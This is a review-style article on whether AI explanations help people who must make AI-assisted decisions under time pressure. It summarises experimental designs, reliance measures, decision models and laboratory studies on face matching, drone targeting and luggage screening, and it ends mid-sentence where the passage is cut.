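# Are AI Explanations Useful When Decisions Must Be Made Quickly?

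## What is being tested and how it is measured

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system proposes an answer and a person makes the final decision. Hospitals, employers and border agencies use it in some form. Designers often add an explanation, hoping that people will accept good advice and catch the AI's mistakes. But an explanation takes time to read and check, and many of these people have only seconds or minutes for each decision.

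An officer at passport control must judge whether a traveller's face matches the photo in the passport. A facial recognition system compares the two images and displays "same person". This proposed answer is the AI's recommendation. The screen might also highlight the parts of the face that counted most in the comparison, or print a sentence about the shape of the jaw. An explanation is anything like this on the display that shows why the AI recommends its answer. The officer has to decide quickly because other passengers are queuing. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) cites targets of 40 to 70 seconds per passenger. Reading the explanation uses some of the time the officer has to examine the face.

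Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, more often speak of transparency than explanation. Transparency is how much of an automated aid's reasoning and expected outcomes the display shows. The two ideas only partly overlap, because showing what the aid expects to happen next adds transparency even if the display gives no reason for the recommendation.

### Advice-first and advice-second

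In an advice-first design, the person sees the recommendation together with the question. In an advice-second design, the person judges alone, then sees the recommendation and may revise. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) calls these designs "AI-before" and "AI-after", and *Who Goes First?* (2022), a study of X-ray reading, calls them "one-step" and "two-step" workflows.

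The order may change what people decide, because the first answer they see can pull their final judgement towards it, an effect called anchoring. It also changes what an experimenter can find out. If the officer sees "same person" at once and then answers "same person", nobody can tell whether she followed the system or would have said so anyway. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) gives this as its reason for showing the recommendation only after a first choice. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 papers on whether people rely on AI at the right moments. They found that 20 used a design with a first judgement and four used one that showed the advice first, with some papers using both. Asking for a first judgement makes reliance easier to measure, but it means that much of the evidence comes from a procedure that asks for two answers, when a hurried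 workplace might allow only one.

### Four ways to make people hurry

Time pressure is a limit or visible clock that gives people less time than they would choose. Experimenters create it in at least four ways.

Experimenters can limit viewing time by removing the material. In the experiment by Hua and colleagues, faces vanished after 2, 5 or 10 seconds, but participants then had as long as they liked to answer. The resumes in *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) disappeared after four minutes. This limits how long participants can look at the material, but not how long they can think about it. If an explanation appears after the material is gone, participants can still take their time reading it, but they can't check it against the material.

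A single time limit on answering covers looking, thinking, reading the advice and entering a reply. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020) used limits of this general kind, between 10 and 25 seconds per question. When a person has two seconds left and no answer, the obvious thing to enter is the AI's recommendation.

A countdown that people may overrun is a milder form of time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues used one in a puzzle task about prescribing medicines to imaginary aliens. It started at 60 seconds for each patient, turned orange at 10 and red at zero, then continued into negative numbers. Participants in the advice-second condition got another 20 seconds to reconsider after seeing the AI's answer. There was no direct penalty for overrunning, but a second clock counted down the whole session, so a slow answer left less time for later patients.

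Finally, experimenters can pay a bonus only for answers given in time. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, asked people to spot fake hotel reviews and paid 50 cents for each correct answer within 30 seconds. Late answers earned no bonus, just like wrong ones, so it was reasonable to risk a quick guess with the AI's help.

Results from one of these set-ups may not carry over to another, because each constrains the decision differently. Removing the faces weakens the person's own judgement but doesn't reduce the time for weighing advice, while a cut-off restricts both. A countdown affects people only as far as they care about it, and a bonus affects them through what they expect to earn. Results also depend on which part of the decision is timed. Swaroop and colleagues summarise earlier advice-second work by Cao and colleagues, in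 which time pressure sometimes raised and sometimes lowered reliance on the AI, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure came.

A time limit doesn't always produce pressure, as a paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out. The paper describes models that compare the time available with the time required. Sixty seconds is plenty for a task that takes ten seconds but far too little for one that takes three minutes. But this comparison isn't enough to predict how people will feel. Haduong and Smith's participants took about 30 seconds per review without a time limit, so a 30-second limit was not demanding for the average person. With the timer running, they took about 20 seconds and did worse, which the researchers attributed to rushing.

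Explanations complicate the comparison further because they make decisions take longer. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), an advice-second experiment, participants took 1.9 times as long over their second decision when the display highlighted important features as when it gave no explanation, 3.2 times as long with a bar chart of the same information, and 4.0 times as long with a text. *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024) reports that decisions took about 41 seconds on average with a recommendation alone and 57 with supporting evidence added. With a 45-second deadline, the average person would finish in the first group but run out of time in the second, so the same deadline would put the two groups under different time pressure.

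### What the experiments count

Accuracy is the share of final answers that are right, although some tasks allow partial credit. For example, Swaroop and colleagues gave half a point for choosing a medicine that worked but was not the best. When the person and the AI together are more accurate than either alone, researchers call this complementarity.

Response time depends on when timing starts. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) presented explanations word by word and started timing only once the whole text had appeared. Its response times therefore leave out any reading people did while the text was appearing, and those seconds would count at a passport desk. Accuracy and response time together give the accuracy-time tradeoff, which is how much accuracy a person gains or loses for each second spent on a decision.

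Overreliance means accepting the AI's recommendation when it is wrong or not the best available. Swaroop and colleagues measure it as the share of these flawed recommendations that match the person's answer. Underreliance means rejecting a correct recommendation when one's own answer is wrong.

Two further measures need a first judgement, and so an advice-second design. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both, which in words come to this:

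- Relative AI reliance = cases the person corrected ÷ all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI right.
- Relative self-reliance = cases where the person kept the right answer ÷ all cases where the person was first right and the AI wrong.

Some papers report the simpler switch fraction, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes as how often people change their first answer to the AI's. It does not measure whether the change improved the answer.

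### Twenty decisions

An invented example shows how these numbers behave. Three officers, Ana, Ben and Carl, each judge the same 20 travellers in an advice-second design. The system is right about 14 travellers and wrong about 6. By coincidence the three officers give identical first answers, 12 of them right:

| | AI right | AI wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officer first right | 8 | 4 |
| Officer first wrong | 6 | 2 |

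There are only two possible answers, so the officer and the system agree in ten cases (both are right in eight and wrong in two) and disagree in the other ten. If we assume that nobody changes an answer the system agrees with, the result depends only on the ten disagreements.

Ana is cautious. She accepts the system's answer in three of the six cases where it would correct her mistake, and in one of the four where it would replace her right answer with a wrong one. She ends with 14 right answers, made up of the eight cases that she and the system both got right at first, the three corrections she accepted, and the three wrong answers she rejected. Her final answers match the system's in three of its six errors, the one she accepted and the two where she had already made the same mistake. Ben accepts five of the six good corrections and two of the four bad ones, and Carl accepts them all.

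| | Ana | Ben | Carl |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final answers matching the AI | 14 of 20 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Accuracy | 14 of 20 (70%) | 15 of 20 (75%) | 14 of 20 (70%) |
| Overreliance rate | 3 of 6 (50%) | 4 of 6 (67%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 3 of 6 (50%) | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) |
| Relative self-reliance | 3 of 4 (75%) | 2 of 4 (50%) | 0 of 4 (0%) |
| Switch fraction | 4 of 10 (40%) | 7 of 10 (70%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |
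| Seconds per traveller | 40 | 25 | 20 |

Ben is more accurate than Ana but also overrelies more. He accepts three more recommendations than she does, which fixes two extra mistakes and adds one new one. With two possible answers, accepting more advice raises accuracy whenever the additional recommendations are right more often than wrong, and overreliance can rise at the same time. Ben spends five more seconds per traveller than Carl and is five percentage points more accurate, a gain of one point per second. Ana spends fifteen more seconds per traveller than Ben and is five points less accurate.

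Ana and Carl have the same accuracy, although one of them weighs each case and the other has stopped judging. You can't tell much about people's accuracy from the share of recommendations they follow unless that share is close to 100%. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates the range of accuracy possible for a given share. By its method, someone who follows 14 of this system's 20 recommendations could score anywhere from 40% to 100%, depending on which 14 they follow. Someone who follows 17 could score from 55% to 85%, and someone who follows all 20 would score 70%.

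Real explanations can make people behave more like Ben. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher relative AI reliance than feature-based explanations, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations improved appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons. Yet participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%). The paper warns against taking the gain as evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong.

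The two travellers whom Ana and the system both got wrong at first can make the overreliance rate misleading. They count towards that rate but not towards relative self-reliance because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, reliance cannot be inferred when the person and the AI agree from the start. This becomes a problem under a deadline. Suppose hurry makes Ana's first answers worse, so that she is initially right about only two of the six travellers the system gets wrong. Even if she keeps both right answers, she still matches the system in four of its six errors. Her overreliance rate rises from 50% to 67%, while her relative self-reliance rises from 75% to 100%. She has relied on the system less but made more mistakes of her own. An advice-first experiment would show only the rise in overreliance because it records no first answers.

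### Isolating the explanation

Suppose an experiment finds that people with an AI's help do worse under a short deadline. The deadline may have hurt their own judgement, their use of the recommendation or their use of the explanation. Swaroop and colleagues always showed a recommendation and an explanation together, so their results concern the package. To learn what time pressure does to the usefulness of an explanation, an experimenter needs people with and without explanations, at two or more deadlines, and everyone must get the recommendation. Invented accuracies for the smallest such experiment might be:

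| | Ample time | Short deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation alone | 72% | 70% |
| Recommendation and explanation | 78% | 69% |

The explanation adds 6 points with ample time and subtracts 1 under the short deadline, so the deadline changes the explanation's value by −1 − 6 = −7 points. A smaller experiment could not give that figure. Someone who tested only the bottom row would see a fall of 9 points, 2 of which would have happened without any explanation. Someone who tested only the short deadline would find that the explanation didn't help and might conclude that people had no time to use it, but that experiment couldn't rule out that the explanation is unhelpful even with ample time. The same subtraction works for overreliance or response time. Adding a group with no AI would show how much the recommendation helps and whether there is any complementarity.

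Haduong and Smith's experiment has the required form: it compares no explanation, highlighted words and generated text, each with and without the time-limited bonus. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) instead separates prediction from explanation by revealing them in stages within a single decision. This is efficient when participants have plenty of time, but if one time limit covered all the stages, they would have only the time left over from earlier stages to consider the explanation.

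An experiment needs at least two deadlines, but two can't show whether an explanation loses value gradually or becomes useless below some threshold. Sample size is a bigger problem. If each participant sees only one combination of explanation and deadline, the estimate of how much the deadline changes the explanation's benefit has twice the standard error of a comparison between two groups with the same total number of participants. Detecting an effect of the same size therefore takes about four times as many people. An experiment large enough to show that explanations help, or that deadlines hurt, can easily be too small to show whether the deadline changes how much explanations help, so a non-significant result is weak evidence that it doesn't.

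## Why a deadline should change the value of an explanation

Psychologists studied hurried decisions for decades before AI systems began recommending answers. Their work gives good reasons to expect a deadline to change how useful an explanation is, but the reasons conflict. A short deadline could make an explanation useless, misleading or more useful than it would be with more time.

### How people adapt to a deadline

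Payne, Bettman and Johnson (1986), in *Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making*, first used a computer to simulate ten ways of choosing among options and counted the elementary steps each one took, such as reading a number or comparing two. The most thorough method multiplied every attribute of every option by its importance and added up the results. A simpler one, elimination by aspects, took the most important attribute, dropped every option that fell below a cutoff, and moved to the next attribute until one option remained. The researchers scored each method on a scale where 1 meant choosing as well as the thorough method with unlimited steps, and 0 meant choosing at random. In one set of problems whose attributes differed widely in importance, a cap of 50 steps lowered the thorough method's score from 1.00 to 0.28, but lowered the score for elimination by aspects only from 0.66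 to 0.65.

The researchers then watched 16 students choose among sets of four gambles. Boxes on a screen hid the probabilities and payoffs, and each box opened only while the mouse pointed at it. With no time limit, students opened boxes an average of 35 times per choice. With 15 seconds, they opened boxes 17 times and looked for 0.49 seconds each time instead of 0.67. They spent 40% of their viewing time on the most likely outcome, up from 37%, and moved slightly towards comparing all the gambles on one outcome at a time, as elimination by aspects requires. Another ten students, who had 25 seconds, also sped up and opened fewer boxes, but they became only marginally more selective and didn't change their search pattern.

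From this, Payne and colleagues proposed that people first speed up, then focus on the most important information, and change strategy only when the deadline is severe. The evidence for that order is weak, since it comes from 26 students and the changes in selectivity and strategy were small. The 15-second limit hurt the quality of choices mainly in the first half of the session, when people had had less practice, so those who work to a deadline every day may cope better than newcomers.

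*The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making* (Maule and Summers, 2016) cites a result that fits the proposed order less well. People who sped up more tended to filter information less, as if speeding up and filtering were alternatives rather than stages. The paper also reconciles two earlier findings. People under time pressure concentrated on negative information in a 1974 experiment by Wright, but on positive information in a 1990 experiment by Svenson, Edland and Slovic. Maule and Summers conclude that people in both studies kept the information that mattered most to the decision, and that this information differed between the studies.

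People who cut down the information they use under a deadline will probably keep the AI's recommendation, because it is short and answers the question directly. A passport officer who relies on one piece of information may read "same person" and press the button. She doesn't need the explanation to finish the task, so it is easy to skip.

### The price of checking

Whether an explanation is worth reading depends on what else the person could do with the time. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time. Accepting its answer takes 5 seconds. Checking takes 20 seconds in all and corrects 60% of the aid's errors, which raises accuracy to 92%. If there is always another case waiting, a minute of work produces:

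| | Decisions | Right | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accept every answer | 12 | 9.6 | 2.4 |
| Check every answer | 3 | 2.76 | 0.24 |

Checking results in 6.84 fewer right answers a minute and 2.16 fewer wrong ones. It is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 3.2 times as much harm as a right answer does good (6.84 ÷ 2.16). Admitting an impostor may well do that much harm, but mislabelling a holiday photo probably doesn't.

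An explanation can raise or lower these figures. If it cuts checking from 20 seconds to 10 and people still correct 60% of errors, checking is worthwhile once an error does 2.1 times as much harm as a right answer does good. If it helps people correct 80% of errors but lengthens checking to 30 seconds, that threshold is 3.3. The second explanation makes people more accurate, but checking with it is slightly harder to justify than checking without an explanation.

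All this assumes a queue. If only three travellers arrive each minute, an officer who accepts every answer gains only 45 seconds of idle time, so she should check them all.

A similar tradeoff appears in tasks without AI. Buser, van Veldhuizen and Zhong (2022), in *Time Pressure Preferences*, asked 209 people to find which two of nine numbers added up to a target. Every time limit increased failures, and even a lenient 60 seconds lowered the share of puzzles solved by 6.5 percentage points. Yet intermediate limits raised the number of correct answers per minute. People don't always balance speed and accuracy well, though. *When time is money* reports experiments in which time spent deciding had an opportunity cost. Participants generally adapted, but under this pressure they earned a lower expected payoff when they aimed for accuracy than when they aimed to save effort.

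As checking becomes more burdensome, it can also stop being worthwhile at all. *AI-Augmented Research* (2026) models readers who can ignore a research result, trust it or verify it. Verifying beats ignoring if the probability that the result is right exceeds the burden of verifying divided by the value of a correct result. It beats trusting if that probability is below 1 minus the burden divided by the harm from a wrong result. Suppose the value and the harm are both 10. If the burden is 2, verifying is the best choice for results with a 20% to 80% chance of being right. If the burden is 4, the range shrinks to 40% to 60%, and at 5 it disappears. A deadline that makes every second of checking more burdensome should narrow the range for hurried people in the same way, until they either trust the AI or ignore it.

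Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models how long a worker should keep checking an AI's draft. If the draft contains an error, each further minute has the same chance of revealing it. Checking is worthwhile only while the probability of an error exceeds this threshold:

average time to find an error ÷ (cost of a missed error − cost of repairing a found one)

If errors take 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with if missed, the threshold is about 0.85%. A worker who knows the AI's error rate and checks optimally lets through errors in 0.85% of drafts, whether the AI errs in 5% of them or 10%. A better AI saves her checking time but doesn't improve her output until its error rate falls below the threshold. If an explanation halves the time needed to find an error, the threshold halves, so fewer errors get through.

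An explanation that only inspires confidence can waste time. In Lijo's example, a worker who thinks the AI errs ten times less often than it does can finish each task about 12 minutes sooner, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. Lijo's model has no deadline, but it shows why speed alone is a poor measure of whether an explanation helps.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested the idea that people weigh effort against reward when deciding whether to check an AI's answer. In five studies, 731 participants solved mazes with a simulated AI. Compared with recommendations alone, explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard but not when it was easy. The reduction was larger when the explanation took less effort to understand, and overreliance also fell when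 accuracy paid more. The studies varied effort and pay, not deadlines. Still, the results suggest that an explanation must make checking the answer much easier than solving the problem alone, and many explanations don't, such as those that people can check only by reading the passage being explained.

People also seem to spend more time on a decision when they see a reason to. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, participants took 54% as long to make their second decision when the AI agreed with their first answer as when it disagreed. Showing the advice first removes that reason to slow down, because people don't yet have an answer of their own that the AI could contradict.

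### A half-read explanation

Lijo assumes that every minute of checking is equally useful. This is reasonable for someone scanning a page for a wrong figure, but less so for someone using an explanation, because the parts that persuade may take a different amount of time to use than the parts that expose an error. Suppose the passport system prints, "The jaw and brow match closely, but the ears differ and counted for little." An officer who stops reading at the comma sees two reasons to accept the match but not the reason to doubt it.

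Highlighting has a similar problem. She can see at once that the system has marked the jaw and brow, but she needs longer to compare them with the traveller's. The marks alone may reassure her that the system has good reasons. Vasconcelos and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that simply being given an explanation can increase trust.

Invented numbers show what this could do to 100 recommendations, 80 of them right:

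| | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice rejected | Accuracy | Overreliance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No explanation | 70 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 78% | 60% |
| Explanation half read | 76 of 80 | 4 of 20 | 80% | 80% |
| Explanation read and checked | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 90% | 30% |

An officer who half-reads the explanation becomes slightly more accurate but also overrelies on the AI more, like Ben in the earlier example. An experimenter who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanation helped slightly.

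### Anchoring and adjustment

The recommendation can influence people in a similar way even without an explanation. In 1974 Tversky and Kahneman described anchoring and adjustment, in which people start from the first answer they see, adjust away from it and stop too soon. Adjusting takes effort, so people tend to stop at the first answer that seems plausible. Lieder and colleagues later argued that stopping early can be a reasonable way to trade accuracy for time. If so, people should adjust even less under a deadline.

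Charvi Rastogi and colleagues built a model of this for AI-assisted decisions in *Deciding Fast and Slow*. It starts from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. A person choosing between two answers combines three ratios, which express how strongly the evidence, the AI's output and her prior beliefs favour one answer over the other. Each ratio has an exponent that represents bias:

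odds = (evidence ratio)^α × (AI ratio)^β × (prior ratio)^γ

The decision-maker chooses whichever answer the odds favour. When the exponents α, β and γ all equal 1, she reasons without bias. If she anchors on the AI, β is above 1 and she gives its output too much weight. If she has confirmation bias, γ is above 1 and she gives her prior beliefs too much weight. A distorted α means she uses the evidence selectively, and a β below −1 means she tends to respond to weak support for an answer by choosing the opposite.

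Suppose the faces favour "different people" by 3 to 1, the AI's output favours "same person" by 2 to 1, and the officer has no prior leaning. Without bias, the odds of a match are 1/3 × 2 = 2/3, and she rejects it. If β is 2, the odds become 1/3 × 4 = 4/3, and she accepts it.

The formula has no term for time, so the researchers ran an experiment to test whether more time weakens anchoring. They asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass a course from ten facts, such as past failures and absences. During 15 training cases, the workers learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then judged 36 cases while seeing the AI's prediction, in blocks that allowed 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per case. In eight of these cases, the researchers had reversed a correct AI prediction. Participants rejected these false predictions 48% of the time with 10 seconds and 67% with 25. The fitted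 trend was an increase of about one percentage point per extra second (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 1.8). In the other cases, they disagreed with the AI about 10% of the time at every time limit.

This fits the idea that more time weakens anchoring, but people with 10 seconds may also have absorbed less about the student. In the passport example, suppose a shorter look weakens the evidence against a match from 3:1 to 1.5:1. The unbiased odds of a match become 2 ÷ 1.5 = 4/3, so the officer accepts the AI's answer even without giving it too much weight. To separate the two effects, the experiment would have needed people working without the AI at each time limit.

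### Dividing limited time between cases

Extra time for one case usually means less for another, so Rastogi and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed total. With two possible answers, the accuracy of the person and AI together is:

P(agree if AI right) × P(AI right) + P(disagree if AI wrong) × P(AI wrong)

Agreeing with the AI helps when the AI is right and hurts when it is wrong. Nobody knows in advance whether it is right, so the rule for allocating time uses the AI's confidence as a guide. It gives high-confidence cases the minimum time and divides the remaining time among low-confidence cases. With an average of 17.5 seconds per case, equal numbers of each kind and a minimum of 10 seconds, low-confidence cases get 25 seconds each.

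The researchers prove that this division is optimal if more time never lowers accuracy on low-confidence cases and never raises it on high-confidence ones. They motivate this with an ideal case in which the AI's confidence tracks its accuracy, and people are better than the AI when it is unsure and worse when it is sure. The condition on high-confidence cases is demanding because it rules out any benefit from extra thought. If extra time helped with both kinds of case, the best division would depend on which kind gained more from the next second.

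A second experiment tested the rule with 479 people. Participants saw three useful facts that the AI lacked, which gave them a chance to correct it. The AI alone was 60% accurate. One group also saw the AI's confidence labeled as low or high.

| Group | Seconds per case | Accuracy, all cases | Accuracy when AI was wrong with low confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AI | 25 | 61.9% | 61.8% |
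| Constant time | 17.5 | 61.5% | 36.4% |
| Random time | 10 or 25 | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| Time by AI confidence | 10 or 25 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| Time by AI confidence, with label | 10 or 25 | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The rule didn't improve overall accuracy. When the AI was wrong and unsure, the group with the label did better than the other assisted groups, but still far worse than people who never saw the AI's answer. Extra time without the label made almost no difference in those cases, which weakens the case for relying on time alone. On high-confidence cases, people who followed the rule without the label agreed with the AI 84% of the time, against about 88% in the constant-time and random-time groups, even though a 10-second limit should have made them agree more. The researchers suspect these participants came to distrust the AI because they spent most of their time on its weakest cases.

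The researchers call the label an explanation, but it showed how sure the AI was, not why the AI gave its answer. No group saw the label when time was held constant, so the experiment can't show whether the label would have worked without the extra seconds. The rule is an early form of adaptive assistance, which adjusts help to the case or the person.

### Advice as a head start

In drift-diffusion models, evidence accumulates noisily from a starting point until it reaches one of two thresholds, and the person gives the corresponding answer. The drift rate is the average speed and direction of this accumulation. Widely spaced thresholds make decisions slower but more accurate, so modelers often represent hurry by moving the thresholds closer together.

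If advice shifts the starting point towards the AI's answer, hurry makes the shift matter more. Suppose the evidence drifts away from a wrong recommendation at rate v, with noise of 1. The thresholds for accepting and rejecting lie at distance A on either side of zero, and the person starts at x. The standard formula for the chance of accepting the wrong answer is:

(e^(2vx) − e^(−2vA)) ÷ (e^(2vA) − e^(−2vA))

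When v = 1, an unhurried person (A = 1) accepts the wrong answer 12% of the time from a neutral start and 23% of the time when advice gives that answer a head start of x = 0.3. For a hurried person (A = 0.5), the same head start raises the error rate from 27% to 62%. The advice therefore adds 11 percentage points of error with ample time and 35 in a hurry.

van Rossum (2025), in *Under Pressure*, a master's thesis at Utrecht University, tested this account with 74 participants. They judged patterns resembling QR codes with advice from either an AI or a human, at 60% or 80% accuracy, with and without time pressure. Advice worked mainly through the starting point, and the bias towards agreeing was generally stronger under time pressure. The pattern for AI advice was more complicated. With enough time, people leaned against the less accurate AI. Time pressure reduced that resistance but didn't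 make people rely more on the accurate AI.

Other studies find that advice affects a different part of the decision process. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) showed people X-rays with advice about whether a bone was broken. In the first experiment, participants responded 90 milliseconds more slowly when the advice supposedly came from an AI than when it supposedly came from other people. In the fitted model, this delay was due to higher thresholds, meaning more caution, and starting preference did not differ. This doesn't contradict van Rossum's result, because every X-ray came with advice, so the study compared advisers and didn't test the effect of having advice at all.

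*Automated decision aids* (2023) applied a related model to an air traffic control task. Participants treated a 75% reliable aid mainly as an adviser, but accumulated evidence directly from the advice of a 95% reliable one. The more reliable aid's advice therefore keeps pushing the decision towards its answer, rather than only giving that answer a head start.

None of these three studies tested explanations, but the models suggest how an explanation could work. An explanation that the reader checks should make the evidence drift faster towards the right answer. One that only reassures the reader should act like more advice, pushing the decision towards the AI's answer whether or not that answer is right.

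### Three rival predictions

These theories lead to different expectations about what happens when hurried people get an explanation as well as a recommendation:

| What hurried people do with the explanation | Overreliance compared with a recommendation alone | Decision time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Leave it unread | About the same | About the same |
| Take it as reassurance | Higher | Same or shorter |
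| Use it to check faster | Lower | Shorter than checking unaided |

Records of where people look can help tell these apart, but the length of the deadline also matters. Suppose the aid is again right 80% of the time, and an explanation cuts the time needed to check its answer from 20 seconds to 10. With 6 seconds per case, nobody can check, so the explanation is useless or merely reassuring. With 12 seconds, people who have the explanation can check and reach 92% accuracy, while people without it must accept the aid's answers and stay at 80%. With 25 seconds, both groups can check and reach 92%. An experimenter who compared only 6 and 25 seconds would find no gain in accuracy at either deadline and would miss the 12-point gain at 12 seconds.

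## Laboratory experiments on recommendations without explanations

Several laboratory experiments have tested how people under time pressure use recommendations without explanations. Most used simple automated aids that display a label such as "target" or "same person". Results differed on whether time pressure made people rely on the aid more and whether that helped them.

### Spotting targets from a drone

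Rice, Keller and colleagues (2009), in *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, asked people to find targets in a simulated drone task using an automated aid. The researchers varied how much time people had and how often the aid was right. People under time pressure depended on the aid more than people with more time to evaluate its recommendations. This improved overall performance when the aid was highly reliable and harmed it when reliability was low.

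*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (Tunstall and Rice, 2013) describes a related experiment, published by Rice and Keller in 2009, in which people did better under time pressure. With enough time, they tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Under time pressure, they tended to comply, and their performance equalled or exceeded the aid's. Time pressure helped because people overruled good advice less often. But a person who only equals the aid adds nothing to its accuracy, so an employer could get the same result by letting the aid decide.

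Tunstall and Rice then varied how hard the targets were to find. Time pressure was less beneficial when the targets were easy to find. This makes sense, because someone who can spot a target at a glance has little to gain from an aid and can still be misled by it.

People who get used to following an aid under time pressure can keep doing so after the pressure is gone. In *Retention of a time pressure heuristic in a target identification task* (2010), 72 students completed two sessions with a 95% reliable aid, with time pressure in both, neither or only one. Those who started under time pressure kept following the aid in the second session even if they had time to overrule it, and they performed just as well. The aid's reliability stayed at 95%, so the experiment can't show how quickly people would drop the habit if the aid got worse.

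Other researchers have not found that time pressure increases reliance. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to search each X-ray image for a gun or knife. The shorter limit lowered accuracy from 90.4% to 83.7%, but there was no sign that it made people depend more on the aid, which was right 85% of the time. Participants were slightly more accurate without the aid (88.3%) than with it (86.3%). The researchers suggest that earlier experiments used much more severe time pressure, and that their own participants had good reason not to depend on an aid no more accurate than they were. Two other luggage experiments, reported in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, also found no overall benefit from time pressure.

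People can also use an aid more without letting it make the decision. In *Effects of Time Pressure on the Use of an Automated Decision Support*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues (2009) had people match missiles to missions and increased the time pressure towards the end. Participants then used the automation more often, but the researchers found no significant change in how they solved the problem.

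### Matching faces

The face-matching experiment by Hua and colleagues gives more detail because it used an advice-second design. Each of the 129 participants, recruited online from the general public, judged 78 pairs of faces, 26 shown for 2 seconds each, 26 for 5 seconds and 26 for 10 seconds. Half the pairs at each duration showed the same person. Participants answered "same" or "different" and said whether they were guessing, fairly sure or certain. They then saw the answer of a simulated facial recognition system and gave a second answer without seeing the faces again. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

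Overall, accuracy rose from 65.3% before the advice to 78.9% after it. The researchers' reported averages also make it possible to work out the first-answer accuracy at each speed:

| | 2 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First answers right | 62.8% | 65.5% | 67.6% |
| Final answers right | 77.6% | 79.3% | 79.8% |
| Gain in percentage points | 14.8 | 13.8 | 12.2 |
| Answers changed between "same" and "different" | 17.7% | 17.0% | 14.8% |

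The gain was significantly larger at 2 seconds than at 10, while the 5-second gain did not differ significantly from either. The advice shrank the gap between the shortest and longest time limits from about 5 points to about 2. An earlier, similar experiment by the same researchers used easier faces and showed the same pattern, but the effects were not statistically significant, perhaps because participants did so well alone that the aid had little to correct.

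Participants never came close to the system's accuracy. They started with the wrong answer on roughly 3,000 of the pairs that the system got right, and switched to the right answer on about half of them (1,513). On the pairs that the system got wrong, they gave up 138 right answers. Participants therefore missed about ten times as many right answers through underreliance as through overreliance.

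### Why worse first answers lead to more switching

Hua and colleagues point out that people who make more mistakes disagree more often with an accurate system, and so have more occasions to switch. This explains the higher rate of changed answers at 2 seconds more simply than hurried people trusting the system more.

With two possible answers, and if the person's errors are unrelated to the aid's, the share of cases on which they disagree is:

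(person's accuracy × aid's error rate) + (person's error rate × aid's accuracy)

Participants were right 67.6% of the time at 10 seconds and 62.8% at 2 seconds, which gives estimated disagreements with the system on 35.1% and 39.2% of pairs. At 10 seconds, they changed 14.8% of their answers, or 42% of the estimated disagreements. If they had also given way in 42% of disagreements at 2 seconds, they would have changed 16.5% of their answers, compared with the 17.7% they did change. On this estimate, more than half of the increase would have happened even if hurry had not affected their willingness to follow the system. The estimate is rough because the participants' errors and the system's were not quite unrelated. The researchers made the simulated system fail on pairs that the real one had found hard to classify, and people may have found them hard too.

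The rest of the increase may have occurred because participants were more willing to defer to the system. They did defer more often when they were unsure. On pairs that the system got right, they switched to its answer 30% of the time after a guess, 16% after a "probably" and 7% after a "definitely". The figures were almost the same on pairs that it got wrong (33%, 15% and 7%). But confidence was similar at all three speeds, so it doesn't readily explain why people switched more at 2 seconds.

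Giving people less time to weigh the advice can have the opposite effect. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) found that people were more likely to follow an AI's suggestions when they had longer to make the final decision. Participants tended to stick to their first answers, so a short final stage may have left them less time to change their minds.

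### Did hurry make people accept more errors?

Hua and colleagues predicted that participants would accept more of the system's errors at shorter viewing times. At every viewing time, the advice lowered accuracy on the pairs the system got wrong, but the size of the drop did not differ significantly between viewing times.

This is weak evidence that hurry is harmless. The system made only two errors at each speed, so each participant had at most two chances per speed to resist one. The test also compared falls in accuracy in percentage points, which can hide a change in how readily people give up a right answer. Suppose people's first answers are right on 50% of the system's errors with ample time and on 36% in a hurry. If accuracy then drops to 34% and 20%, it has fallen by 16 points in both conditions, but people have given up about a third of their right answers with ample time and nearly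 half in a hurry.

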